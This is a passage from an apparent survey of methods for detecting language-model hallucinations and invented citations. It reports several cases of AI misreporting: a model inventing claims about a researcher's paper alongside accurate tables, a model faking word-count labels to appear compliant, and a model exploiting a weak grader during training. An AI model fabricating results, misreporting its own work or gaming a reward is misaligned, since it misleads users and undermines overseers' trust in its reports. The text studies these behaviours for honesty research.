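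The best evidence that withdrawals can be informative comes from *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which tracked models' answers over several turns of pressure. By the fourth turn, models had changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers but only about 10% of their right ones. At those rates, if 30% of the first answers were wrong, 68% of the answers that models abandoned would have been wrong. A likely reason is that a model that does not know the answer spreads its probability over several options, so even a small disturbance can change which one it gives.

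That reasoning fails for errors the model has learned firmly. In Tran's experiment, repeated requests over the next three turns corrected only 2 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 wrong answers.

#### Offering a way out

Tran also tried following up by telling the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly and 62% of those it had twice answered right. That left about 5 wrong answers and 43 right ones, which raised the share of right answers from 58% to about 90% but discarded about 71 right answers.

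The offer is a crude filter, and this result comes from one small model. Still, the offer was informative even though the model could not correct its errors. When a challenge requires another answer, such a model can only repeat the error or guess again.

#### Asking for a confidence score

Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points, which they take as a sign that its confidence tracks its accuracy. But Gemini got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by rating its confidence at 100 every time. The score may therefore reflect little more than Gemini's accuracy.

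High ratings for wrong answers are common in current models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six leading models answer questions about a folder of financial documents and state their confidence with each answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave all 123 of its answers a rating of at least 90, and 17% of them were wrong. (The automatic scoring rejected some correct answers that used an unexpected format, so the true error rate may be lower.)

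### Instability over a longer conversation

A single follow-up gives a model one chance to change its answer. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep asking questions until the conversation contains 20 answers, and look for sudden swings. They expect a model to contradict itself more when its first answer was wrong.

They don't judge the contradictions by reading the answers. A small classifier, which they train on answers already labelled right or wrong, examines the model's internal activity and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hallucination. If S(k) is the score of the answer at turn k, their measure, SpikeScore, is the largest value in the conversation of

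|S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

This value is large when the score jumps and comes straight back. Successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3, while a steady climb through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives 0.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six sets of questions on trivia, common sense, reading and mathematics. They trained the classifier on one set and tested it on the other five. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher SpikeScore than a randomly chosen right one 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the model (chance would be 50%). Applying the classifier alone to the first answer gave 57% to 58%. The strongest rival method reached 74% to 75%, so SpikeScore's advantage over it was small in some models. SpikeScore did better, at 76% to 87%, on two sets of questions that the models answered with the help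 of retrieved documents.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the figure must be at least 77.5% if the averages and spread of the scores meet certain conditions, and they report that Llama 3.1 8B's pooled scores meet them. However, with one choice of training questions, that model's measured figure averages 74.5% over the five test sets. The conditions therefore can't hold for every one of those sets separately, so the proof does not guarantee 77.5% on any particular kind of question.

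The results support the idea that a false answer leaves a model less stable, but a chatbot user cannot apply the method. It requires 19 extra answers for each one it checks, as well as access to the model's internal activity or, in weaker versions, to data such as the probabilities of its words. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it disagreed with a reference answer, and they did not test the method on invented references. They also did not test whether a person who read the same conversations could spot the contradictions without the scores.

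### An admission after the files had been checked

In September 2026 Sánchez was preparing his paper with the help of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model and one of the six he had tested. Across several replies, it produced accurate tables from his result files and three invented claims about the paper. It misdescribed the purpose of one script, wrote that the paper had no test requiring long chains of look-ups, and based a mock hostile review on a set of tested models it had not verified. The tables and the inventions had the same tone and apparent confidence.

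Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and challenged the model. He did not trust its assurances, so he checked the source documents. After that, the model wrote that the tables were real and the fabrications were its own.

Sánchez presents this as a single observation and does not use it to estimate how often the model fabricates. He had already established the facts from the files before the model's admission, so he learned nothing new about them from it. The case doesn't show that the model would have withdrawn the claims without his check. Models have readily apologized for right answers, so an admission prompted only by his doubts would have been weak evidence that the claims were false.

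### Confessions with a separate reward

In an ordinary conversation, the training that shapes a model's answers also shapes its reply to a challenge. A model may have learned to defend its claims if raters preferred confident answers, or to back down if they preferred agreeable ones. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this influence by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer.

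After the model answers, a fixed message instructs it to report on that answer. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. During training, a separate grading model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. The model can therefore earn a high reward for an answer that fools its grader and another for admitting this in the report.

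In one of OpenAI's examples, a model invented evidence that it had followed an instruction. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee, but in its answer it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted the words. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

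Asking "Are you sure?" usually reveals doubt. A system can request a confession after any answer, so the request need not suggest that something is wrong. The system also asks only what the model did, not for a better answer. This removes much of the pressure to please, although a trained model could still learn to confess too much.

OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behavior. That is a percentage of all answers, including those that broke no instructions, so the share of bad answers that went unconfessed must be higher.

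The results for hallucination are more useful here. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these figures for five hallucination tests:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not contain one | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed after about 21% of its sound answers. Hallucinations appeared in 78% of the answers it confessed to, compared with 44% of all answers and about 6% of those it did not confess to. This is a good result if the test is whether the model withdraws false claims more often than true ones, though roughly one confession in five was false.

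In another experiment, OpenAI tested whether a model would learn to fool the confession grader too, by training it with a weak grader for both its main answers and its confessions. In its main answers, the model increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly all cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is usually easier to write than a coherent false one that satisfies the grader. It describes the whole method as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computation and data.

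Most missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. A model may or may not recognize that a reference it gives is wrong. In the brownie conversation, o1-preview's reasoning had already noted that it could not retrieve real web addresses, which a confession could report. But a model that assigns the wrong author to a half-remembered paper may not notice the error, and then even an honest confession would omit it.

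## Asking about the same claim in separate sessions

A separate session contains neither the model's earlier answer nor the user's doubt, both of which make a model's reply to a challenge hard to interpret. In each of a few fresh conversations, the user asks for the same detail of the claim as if for the first time, then compares the replies to see whether they agree.

With a model, the reason to expect a difference is statistical. If the possible replies have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance that two independent sessions give the same reply is

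p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a model has learned who wrote a paper and gives the right name 95% of the time. Two sessions will then agree at least 90% of the time. If it has learned nothing about the paper and picks among 20 equally likely names, they will agree 5% of the time. But agreement will be just as high if the model gives the same wrong name 95% of the time, so comparing sessions is reliable only to the extent that such errors are rare.

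### Direct and indirect queries

Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a test for invented references, which they ran on six models:

1. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and had the model list five existing references on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model.
2. They labelled each title real or invented by searching the web for it. The labels serve only to grade the test.
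3. They asked the model ten times whether the title existed. The share of answers containing "yes" is the direct score.
4. They asked who wrote it in three separate sessions. The same model then compared the author lists in pairs and estimated how far the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The average is the indirect score.
5. A title with a score below some cut-off counts as invented.

One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one session the model named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein as the authors. In another it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The lists share no names, so their overlap is 0%. If a third session had repeated the second list, the overlaps between the three pairs would have been 0%, 0% and 100%, for a score of 33%. A reply that doesn't list authors, such as a statement that the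 model can't find the paper, also counts as zero overlap.

| Model | Titles invented | Best single kind of query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct and indirect about equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct |

For GPT-4, the indirect score ranked a random real title above a random invented one about 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of three direct wordings. Neither kind of query worked well for the two smaller Llama models. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best results for every model, probably because the two kinds of query fail on different titles. A direct query tends to get a "yes" for any plausible-sounding title, such as a survey of a well-known topic, while an indirect query can fail on a real paper whose authors the model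 never learned.

The paper lists the indirect scores of 30 random invented titles and 30 random real ones for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Flagging every title that scores below 0.3 gives these counts:

| | Invented titles flagged | Real titles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The samples are small, and choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores makes the test look better than it is. Still, judging by the counts, GPT-4 seems to have done better because it remembered who wrote real works. ChatGPT produced the exact titles of two real books, *Handbook of Imaging Materials* and *Statistical Inference: An Integrated Approach*, but its author lists for each had no overlap.

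Questions about a paper's authors are hard for models to answer correctly. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had several models generate references on 50 computer science topics, and authors were the least accurate part of the reference in every model. Questions about the year or journal might be easier, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that the same paper can appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a journal article, so truthful answers to those questions can vary too.

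The invented titles that passed tended to resemble real ones. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It attributed another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, to John Tukey, author of *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three sessions. *GhostCite* describes models as building fake citations from the names, venues and terms most common in a field. If so, a model asked about a title in a field with one dominant author will often name that author in every session.

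Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models often contain enough information to tell their real references from their invented ones, so a different way of generating text might reduce fabrication without new training. This conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4 but less so for the small Llama models. They acknowledge that a publication index is more accurate for checking references, and they call their own method impractically expensive. The GPT-4 queries cost about $74 for 1,000 titles at 2023 prices. The method's main appeal is for claims that no index covers.

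### Comparing whole answers

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) apply the same principle to any text a model writes. They take one answer, generate 20 more from the same prompt, and check each sentence of the original against all 20. In one version, they ask a model whether each new answer supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence that gets 14 noes and 6 yeses scores 0.7.

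This needs no follow-up question, but it is less precise than asking about authors. Twenty short biographies of the same person won't all mention the same school, so a true but minor detail can get a high score because the other answers leave it out. An indirect query avoids this by asking for the detail every time.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the method scored above 93% on a measure that is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Flagging sentences at random would score 73%, because that many were false, and flagging them by GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 83%. The method is clearly informative,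 but its score would be lower on text with fewer errors.

A user can also repeat the original request for references and keep only those that recur. Naser sent each of his prompts to every model three times. Of the citations that a model gave at least twice, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. This filter doesn't require asking about individual papers, but it discards many real references that appear only once.

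The 88.9% figure may be too high for references recalled from memory, because Naser does not say whether he excluded prompts that supplied a list of papers. Papers from such a list are likely to be real and to recur, regardless of what the model remembers.

### Combining several measures

There are many ways to measure how much a set of answers varies. A popular one, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

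−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of the probability that falls in group C. If all the answers mean the same, the result is 0. If they divide evenly among five meanings, it is log 5, or about 1.6. Other measures compare the wording of the answers or treat similarity as a matter of degree.

Since no measure is best everywhere, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine four of them while limiting false alarms. They first collect 1,000 questions that the model answers reliably. For a new question, they count how many of these *n* reliable questions have a score at least as high as the new one. If the count is *m*, the new question's p-value on that measure is

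(1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*)

With *m* = 19 and *n* = 1,000, the p-value is about 0.02, so answers to questions the model knows rarely vary this much. The method sorts the p-values from four measures from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, and leaving out a small safety margin, it compares them in order with thresholds of 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, and raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below its threshold. Values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.40 would trigger an alarm because 0.022 is below 0.024. Two moderately suspicious scores can therefore trigger an alarm together when neither would alone. Li and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in their experiments to bring the actual false-alarm rate to 10%.

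At that rate, the method caught 82% to 91% of hallucinations on a set of trivia questions and 57% to 71% on a set of questions about passages of text, depending on the model. It beat all four individual measures in only three of eight tests, but it never did very badly. Comparing wording was the best single measure for two models on the passage questions but the worst for all four models on trivia. There, it caught only 30% of one model's hallucinations, compared with 86% for the combined method.

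Li and colleagues label hallucinations in a way that makes these results look better than they are. They count a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers match the reference answer. If 15 are right and 5 are wrong, the question counts as a hallucination, even though the model usually gets it right. Such questions have inconsistent answers by definition, so flagging them counts as a success for a consistency test. A user who wants to know whether one particular answer is false should expect the test to be less accurate. Li and colleagues also tested only small open models, the newest from 2024.

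### Borrowing from police and intelligence interviews

Agrawal and colleagues took one idea from investigative interviewing. Zhu and Yang (2026) adapted several complete procedures in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* to find out whether a model's training text included information about a particular person or organisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. The same procedures could help distinguish a remembered subject from an invented one.

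Each prompt gives a name and a list of related names as clues, then asks who or what the subject is. The format comes from the Scharff technique, an intelligence-gathering method in which the interviewer seems to know a lot already and leaves gaps for the source to fill. Zhu and Yang vary the prompt in five ways and measure how similar the answers are. A small classifier, trained on known cases, uses these similarities to predict whether the model has seen the subject.

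For the main tests they used open models whose training data are public, so they could take 1,000 real people and 1,000 real organisations from the training text. To invent a subject, they joined half of one real name to half of another. The table gives the chance that the method rates a random real subject as more familiar than a random invented one, using the best of four classifiers:

| What changes between prompts | Model for the idea | People, OpenLLaMA 7B | Organisations, OpenLLaMA 7B | People, Qwen2.5 72B |
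|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the model's word choice | Interviewing witnesses separately | 96.5% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| Order of the clues | Recalling events in a different order | 97.0% | 87.7% | 93.8% |
| Selection of clues | Recalling events from another perspective | 96.9% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Number of clues, rising one at a time | Gradual disclosure of evidence | 88.5% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
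| One clue replaced by an unrelated one | False evidence, as in the Reid technique | 94.3% | 80.1% | 88.7% |

Gradual disclosure did worst for people on both models. This fits the suspicion that a technique designed for suspects with something to hide helps little here. But Zhu and Yang scored it differently, comparing each answer only with the one before, which may explain some of the gap.

A more serious problem with the high figures is that the test may partly measure whether the clues belong together. All the clues for a real person came from one Wikipedia article, whereas those for an invented person came from many unrelated articles. Given a list of teammates, clubs and stadiums, almost any model would describe a footballer every time, even without information about the person. Qwen's answers support this explanation, since they often described the list as looking like a random assortment.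 Invented references usually come with a fitting journal, field and co-authors, so they are harder to detect than these invented people. A better test would give each invented person a coherent set of clues.

Qwen's answers about many unknown subjects also contained similar disclaimers, which made them more alike and therefore more like its answers about known ones. A consistency test should count such replies as abstentions, as Agrawal and colleagues effectively did by giving them zero overlap. This will matter more as models get better at declining to answer.

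Apart from Naser's audit of mostly smaller commercial models, all these tests used models well behind those now in use. The results show that the method can work, but they don't give reliable error rates for a current frontier model.

### Errors that do not vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that a consistency test is bound to miss. They asked models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 further answers to each. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing.

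They then tested how well several methods could tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wrong answers varied, semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 82% to 92% of the time. When the errors were self-consistent, the figure fell to between 36% and 54%, where 50% is chance. This drop follows almost by definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have no semantic entropy.

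The more important finding concerns how common such errors are. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistency tests may therefore miss a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve. (Tan and colleagues sampled with less randomness than Agrawal and colleagues, so some of these errors might have varied under Agrawal's settings.)

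Asking the model directly whether its answer was true did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 53% to 75%. A direct question can therefore provide some information when repeated answers provide none, which may be another reason Agrawal's combined score did best. Different models also tend to make different errors, which is an argument for using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

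Training can also reduce variation in a model's answers without making them more accurate. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, and on those questions methods based on sampling did no better than chance. Raising the randomness well above the usual setting only reduced the share of such questions to 38%.

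The uniformity seems to come from post-training. In Qwen3 14B, the share of questions where all answers fell into one group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% after post-training. In another model family, Liu traced most of the increase to training on preferences between answers. The effect depends heavily on the training recipe, since the share was only 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. A benchmark of misconceptions is also an especially hard case, because the same wrong answer may appear many times in a model's training data.

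Invented references can become consistent in this way too. The education researcher Ben Williamson found scholars citing an article under his name that he had never written. He traced the citation through Google Scholar, where a growing number of papers cite it as real, according to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a later analysis of the same reference. That analysis found that such inventions follow predictable patterns, combining real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

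Once enough published papers cite a fake article, a new model may learn the citation as it would learn a real one. It would then name the same authors in every session, so the reference would pass the test even though the article doesn't exist. Strictly speaking, the model would no longer be fabricating, because it would be repeating a citation from its training data.

### How often an alarm is right

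Even a fairly accurate test can give mostly false alarms if few of the references are invented. Suppose a test catches 80% of invented references and wrongly flags 20% of real ones. If 200 out of 1,000 references are invented, it flags 160 of them and 160 of the 800 real ones, so only half its alarms are right. If 600 are invented, it flags 480 of them and 80 of the 400 real ones, so 86% of its alarms are right.

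The same calculation for the lowest rate of invention in Naser's audit and the highest in *GhostCite* shows how much the meaning of a result depends on the model:

| Share of references invented | Flagged references that are invented | Unflagged references that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (GPT-5-mini, Naser) | 34% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 94.9% (worst model, *GhostCite*) | 99% | 82% |

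If a model rarely invents references, those that pass the test are probably real, but so are two out of three of those it flags. A flagged reference is almost certainly fake when the model nearly always invents them, but so are most of the references that pass.

The small samples in Agrawal's paper suggest that the indirect query flagged about 90% of GPT-4's invented titles and about 17% of its real ones. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, so about 83% of the flagged titles would have been invented. If a model invented only 10% of its titles and the query flagged invented and real titles at the same rates, about 38% of the flagged titles would be invented.

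The table is also based on the assumption that the test works equally well on every model, which is unlikely. Stronger models remember more authors, so they should cause fewer false alarms, but if Tan and colleagues are right, more of their remaining errors will be consistent across sessions, and the test will miss them. Most of the references the test flags on a good model may well be real, so anyone using it should look them up before deleting them.

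## Self-verification and cross-examination by a second model

Comparing separate sessions works for checking a single detail, such as who wrote a paper, but someone has to choose the detail. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so some procedures use a model to select which ones to check. In self-verification, the model that wrote the answer also writes questions about its claims, answers them, and keeps or drops each claim, without outside information. In cross-examination, a second model, or a second copy of the same one, writes the questions.

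Without new information, self-verification can help only if the model answers the checking questions more reliably than it answered the original one. That depends largely on which questions it is asked and what is in its context when it answers them.

### Questions a model writes about its own draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, set out a procedure with four steps:

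1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the results of the check.

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT listed politicians born in New York and put Hillary Clinton first. The answer to the checking question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" was Chicago, and the final list left her out.

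The procedure has four versions, which differ in how the model carries out the check:

- Joint: the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view.
- Two-step: it writes the questions with the draft in view, then answers them all in a new prompt that contains only the questions.
- Factored: it answers each question in a separate prompt.
- Factor and revise: it does the same, then uses a further prompt for each question to judge whether the answer agrees with the draft.

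The researchers tested these versions on Llama 65B, an open base model, which they prompted with worked examples. The tasks were 56 requests for people of a given profession born in a given city, 55 requests for members of a Wikipedia category (such as Mexican animated horror films), 418 factual questions with several short answers each, and a set of biographies.

| Version | Birthplace lists | Category lists | Short answers (F1) | Biographies |
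|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

The percentages are the share of listed items or stated facts that were correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answers that were correct and the share of all correct answers that the model gave.

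#### Why hiding the draft helps

Every version that hid the draft did better than the joint one. When the model can see the draft, it can repeat a wrong name from it in its answers to the checking questions. The gap between the two-step and factored versions means little, since on the birthplace lists it is about six wrong names across all 56 questions.

On the category lists, the factored version did better with open questions (22%) than with yes-or-no questions that contained the claim (19%). Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Open questions brought no benefit in the joint version, where the draft was in view and both kinds of question gave 15%.

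Llama answered about 70% of the checking questions on the birthplace task correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. The check works here largely because the checking questions are easier than the original task. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to go from a city to people, and few texts are organized that way. A question about one politician's birthplace goes from a person to a city, as biographies do.

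#### Correct facts lost in the check

On the birthplace lists, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones. Over the whole test, about 33 right and 165 wrong names became 21 right and 38 wrong. The joint version was much less selective on the category lists, where it removed 58% of the wrong items and 45% of the right ones. (The losses for the two-step version on that task are unclear, because its published counts would give a precision of 49%, not 21%.)

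For the biographies, multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were right gives a rough estimate of the losses:

| Version | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The explicit comparison in the last version apparently recovered true facts that the factored version had dropped, while removing more false ones. On the short-answer questions, the factored version raised the share of the right answers that the model gave from 38% to 46%.

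None of these tasks involved references, but the biography results suggest that references would be harder. A commercial system that searched the web did better than any version of the procedure on very rare facts, and the authorship of a minor paper is usually that rare.

### Cross-examination

In Cohen, Hamri and colleagues' *LM vs LM* (2023), one model, the examiner, questions the model that made a claim. The examiner writes questions about the claim, and the other model answers them one at a time. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns, before ruling the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear ruling, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations, the procedure counts the claim as rejected.

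One examination began with the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera or any other gods are associated with marriage. The witness answered the first question with Hymenaeus, and said that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. The witness confirmed Hymenaeus's role in a follow-up, and the examiner ruled the claim incorrect. The decisive question asked for the original fact again. About 60% of the examinations in a hand-checked sample also included a paraphrase of the original question.

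Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. LAMA and PopQA test simple facts through sentences to complete or questions to answer, TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and Natural Questions consists of real users' queries. The table shows results with ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected.

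| Benchmark | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | Recall of "Are you sure?" | Precision and recall of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 87% | 76% | 25% | 49%, 52% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 85% | 81% | 18% | 49%, 67% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 82% | 76% | 29% | 63%, 61% |
| PopQA | 54% | 87% | 84% | 36% | 70%, 61% |

The last two columns are baselines. In one, the model was asked whether it was sure, yes or no, and in the other it was told in advance to answer "I don't know" if unsure. Asking "Are you sure?" was about as precise as cross-examination but missed most of the errors. The table implies that the examiner wrongly rejected about 3% of the true claims on LAMA, 4% on TriviaQA, 14% on Natural Questions and 15% on PopQA. On PopQA, 54% of all claims were false, compared with about 18% of those the examiner accepted.

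The experiment doesn't establish that the follow-up questions matter much. When GPT-3 played both roles on Natural Questions, F1 was 78.0 with follow-ups and 68.3 without them, but the higher score came from a majority vote of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so some of the benefit may come from repetition.

#### An examiner that knows no more than the witness

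When the same model is both examiner and examinee, the examiner has no knowledge that the examinee lacks. It can still detect that two answers conflict, or that an answer contradicts something a claim implies, but it can't detect a false claim that is consistent with the examinee's other answers.

In one case, the claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the witness answered eight, with three edges meeting at each. That describes a cube, whereas an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The witness's answers were nevertheless consistent with each other. In the hand-checked sample, the witness had given at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim.

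The researchers also told the models to produce false answers on purpose, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its deliberate falsehoods, compared with 76% to 84% of its sincere errors. Some deliberate falsehoods were absurd and therefore easy to spot, but the difference also fits the contrast between liars and confabulating witnesses, since only liars know the truth.

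Recall did not improve when the examiner was more knowledgeable than the model it examined. When ChatGPT examined claims by the much weaker LLaMA-7B, its recall was between 74% and 77%, slightly lower on each benchmark than when it examined its own claims.

*Cross-Examiner* (2025) later adapts the idea to explanations. Its system extracts statements from a model's explanation, asks the model yes-or-no questions about them, and compares the replies with those the explanation implies. This tests whether the explanation is consistent with the model's other answers, so an invented but coherent explanation could also pass.

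### Training a model to check itself

Instead of running a separate procedure after each answer, a developer can train the model to check itself as it writes. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, call their method VeriFY. They built training examples from trivia questions in this order:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a related checking question, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
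3. The first model answers the checking question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the checking question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

Many of these examples contain wrong answers, which the model could learn as facts. In the version shown below, the researchers kept the wrong answers in the text but trained the model only on what followed the last one. The table gives the percentages of TriviaQA questions that each model answered right and wrong. Each model abstained on the rest.

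| Model | Before training | VeriFY | Repeated sampling | Trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 right, 22.0 wrong | 74.7, 10.0 | 74.0, 11.3 | 64.3, 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1, 32.2 | 61.1, 10.5 | 54.9, 6.9 | 52.9, 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9, 14.8 | 75.8, 9.7 | 58.4, 2.1 | 70.2, 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8, 23.1 | 70.9, 7.2 | 72.8, 13.7 | 62.4, 6.4 |

"Repeated sampling" means the model abstained when several of its answers to the same question disagreed. "Trained to abstain" means the developers taught it to decline questions it had got wrong.

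VeriFY removed more wrong answers than right ones in every model, but the ratio varied widely. Gemma 2 9B lost 2.3 points of right answers and 12 points of wrong ones, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.1 and 5.1. Whether losing those right answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, Llama scores 66.1 with VeriFY and 56.3 with repeated sampling. If a wrong answer loses three points, Llama scores 46.7 with VeriFY and 52.1 with repeated sampling.

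The advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, a benchmark that Altinisik and colleagues did not use for training, the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were right rose from 44% to 54%, so almost half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

The choice of training examples is a likely weakness. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second did not agree. They discarded cases in which the model repeated a wrong answer, so agreement in the training data always meant that the answer was right, and the training did not prepare the model for errors it makes consistently.

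The model also has to learn from its own mistakes. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on only 0.3% of questions after being trained on examples generated by Gemma 2 9B. The examples reflected Gemma's uncertainty, which was evidently a poor guide to Qwen's.

### Errors the checker shares

Recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could judge whether a statement of a fact was correct before they could produce the fact. Frontier models show a similar gap. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores it was given, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

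If GPT-5.4 judged its own answers equally well, about 87% of those it accepted would be right. But the researchers made the incorrect scores by altering correct ones. A model's own wrong answer should be harder for it to reject, because the model has already rated that answer as probable.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six small open models judge their own answers to questions about medical images. In a fresh session, each model saw the image, the question and its own proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. After the researchers allowed for differences in how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's.

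Even when the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. The checks differed from those in Chain-of-Verification, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. Llama's checking questions were easier to answer than the original request for a list. The medical models had to answer the same question about the same image, so whatever had misled them the first time could mislead them again.

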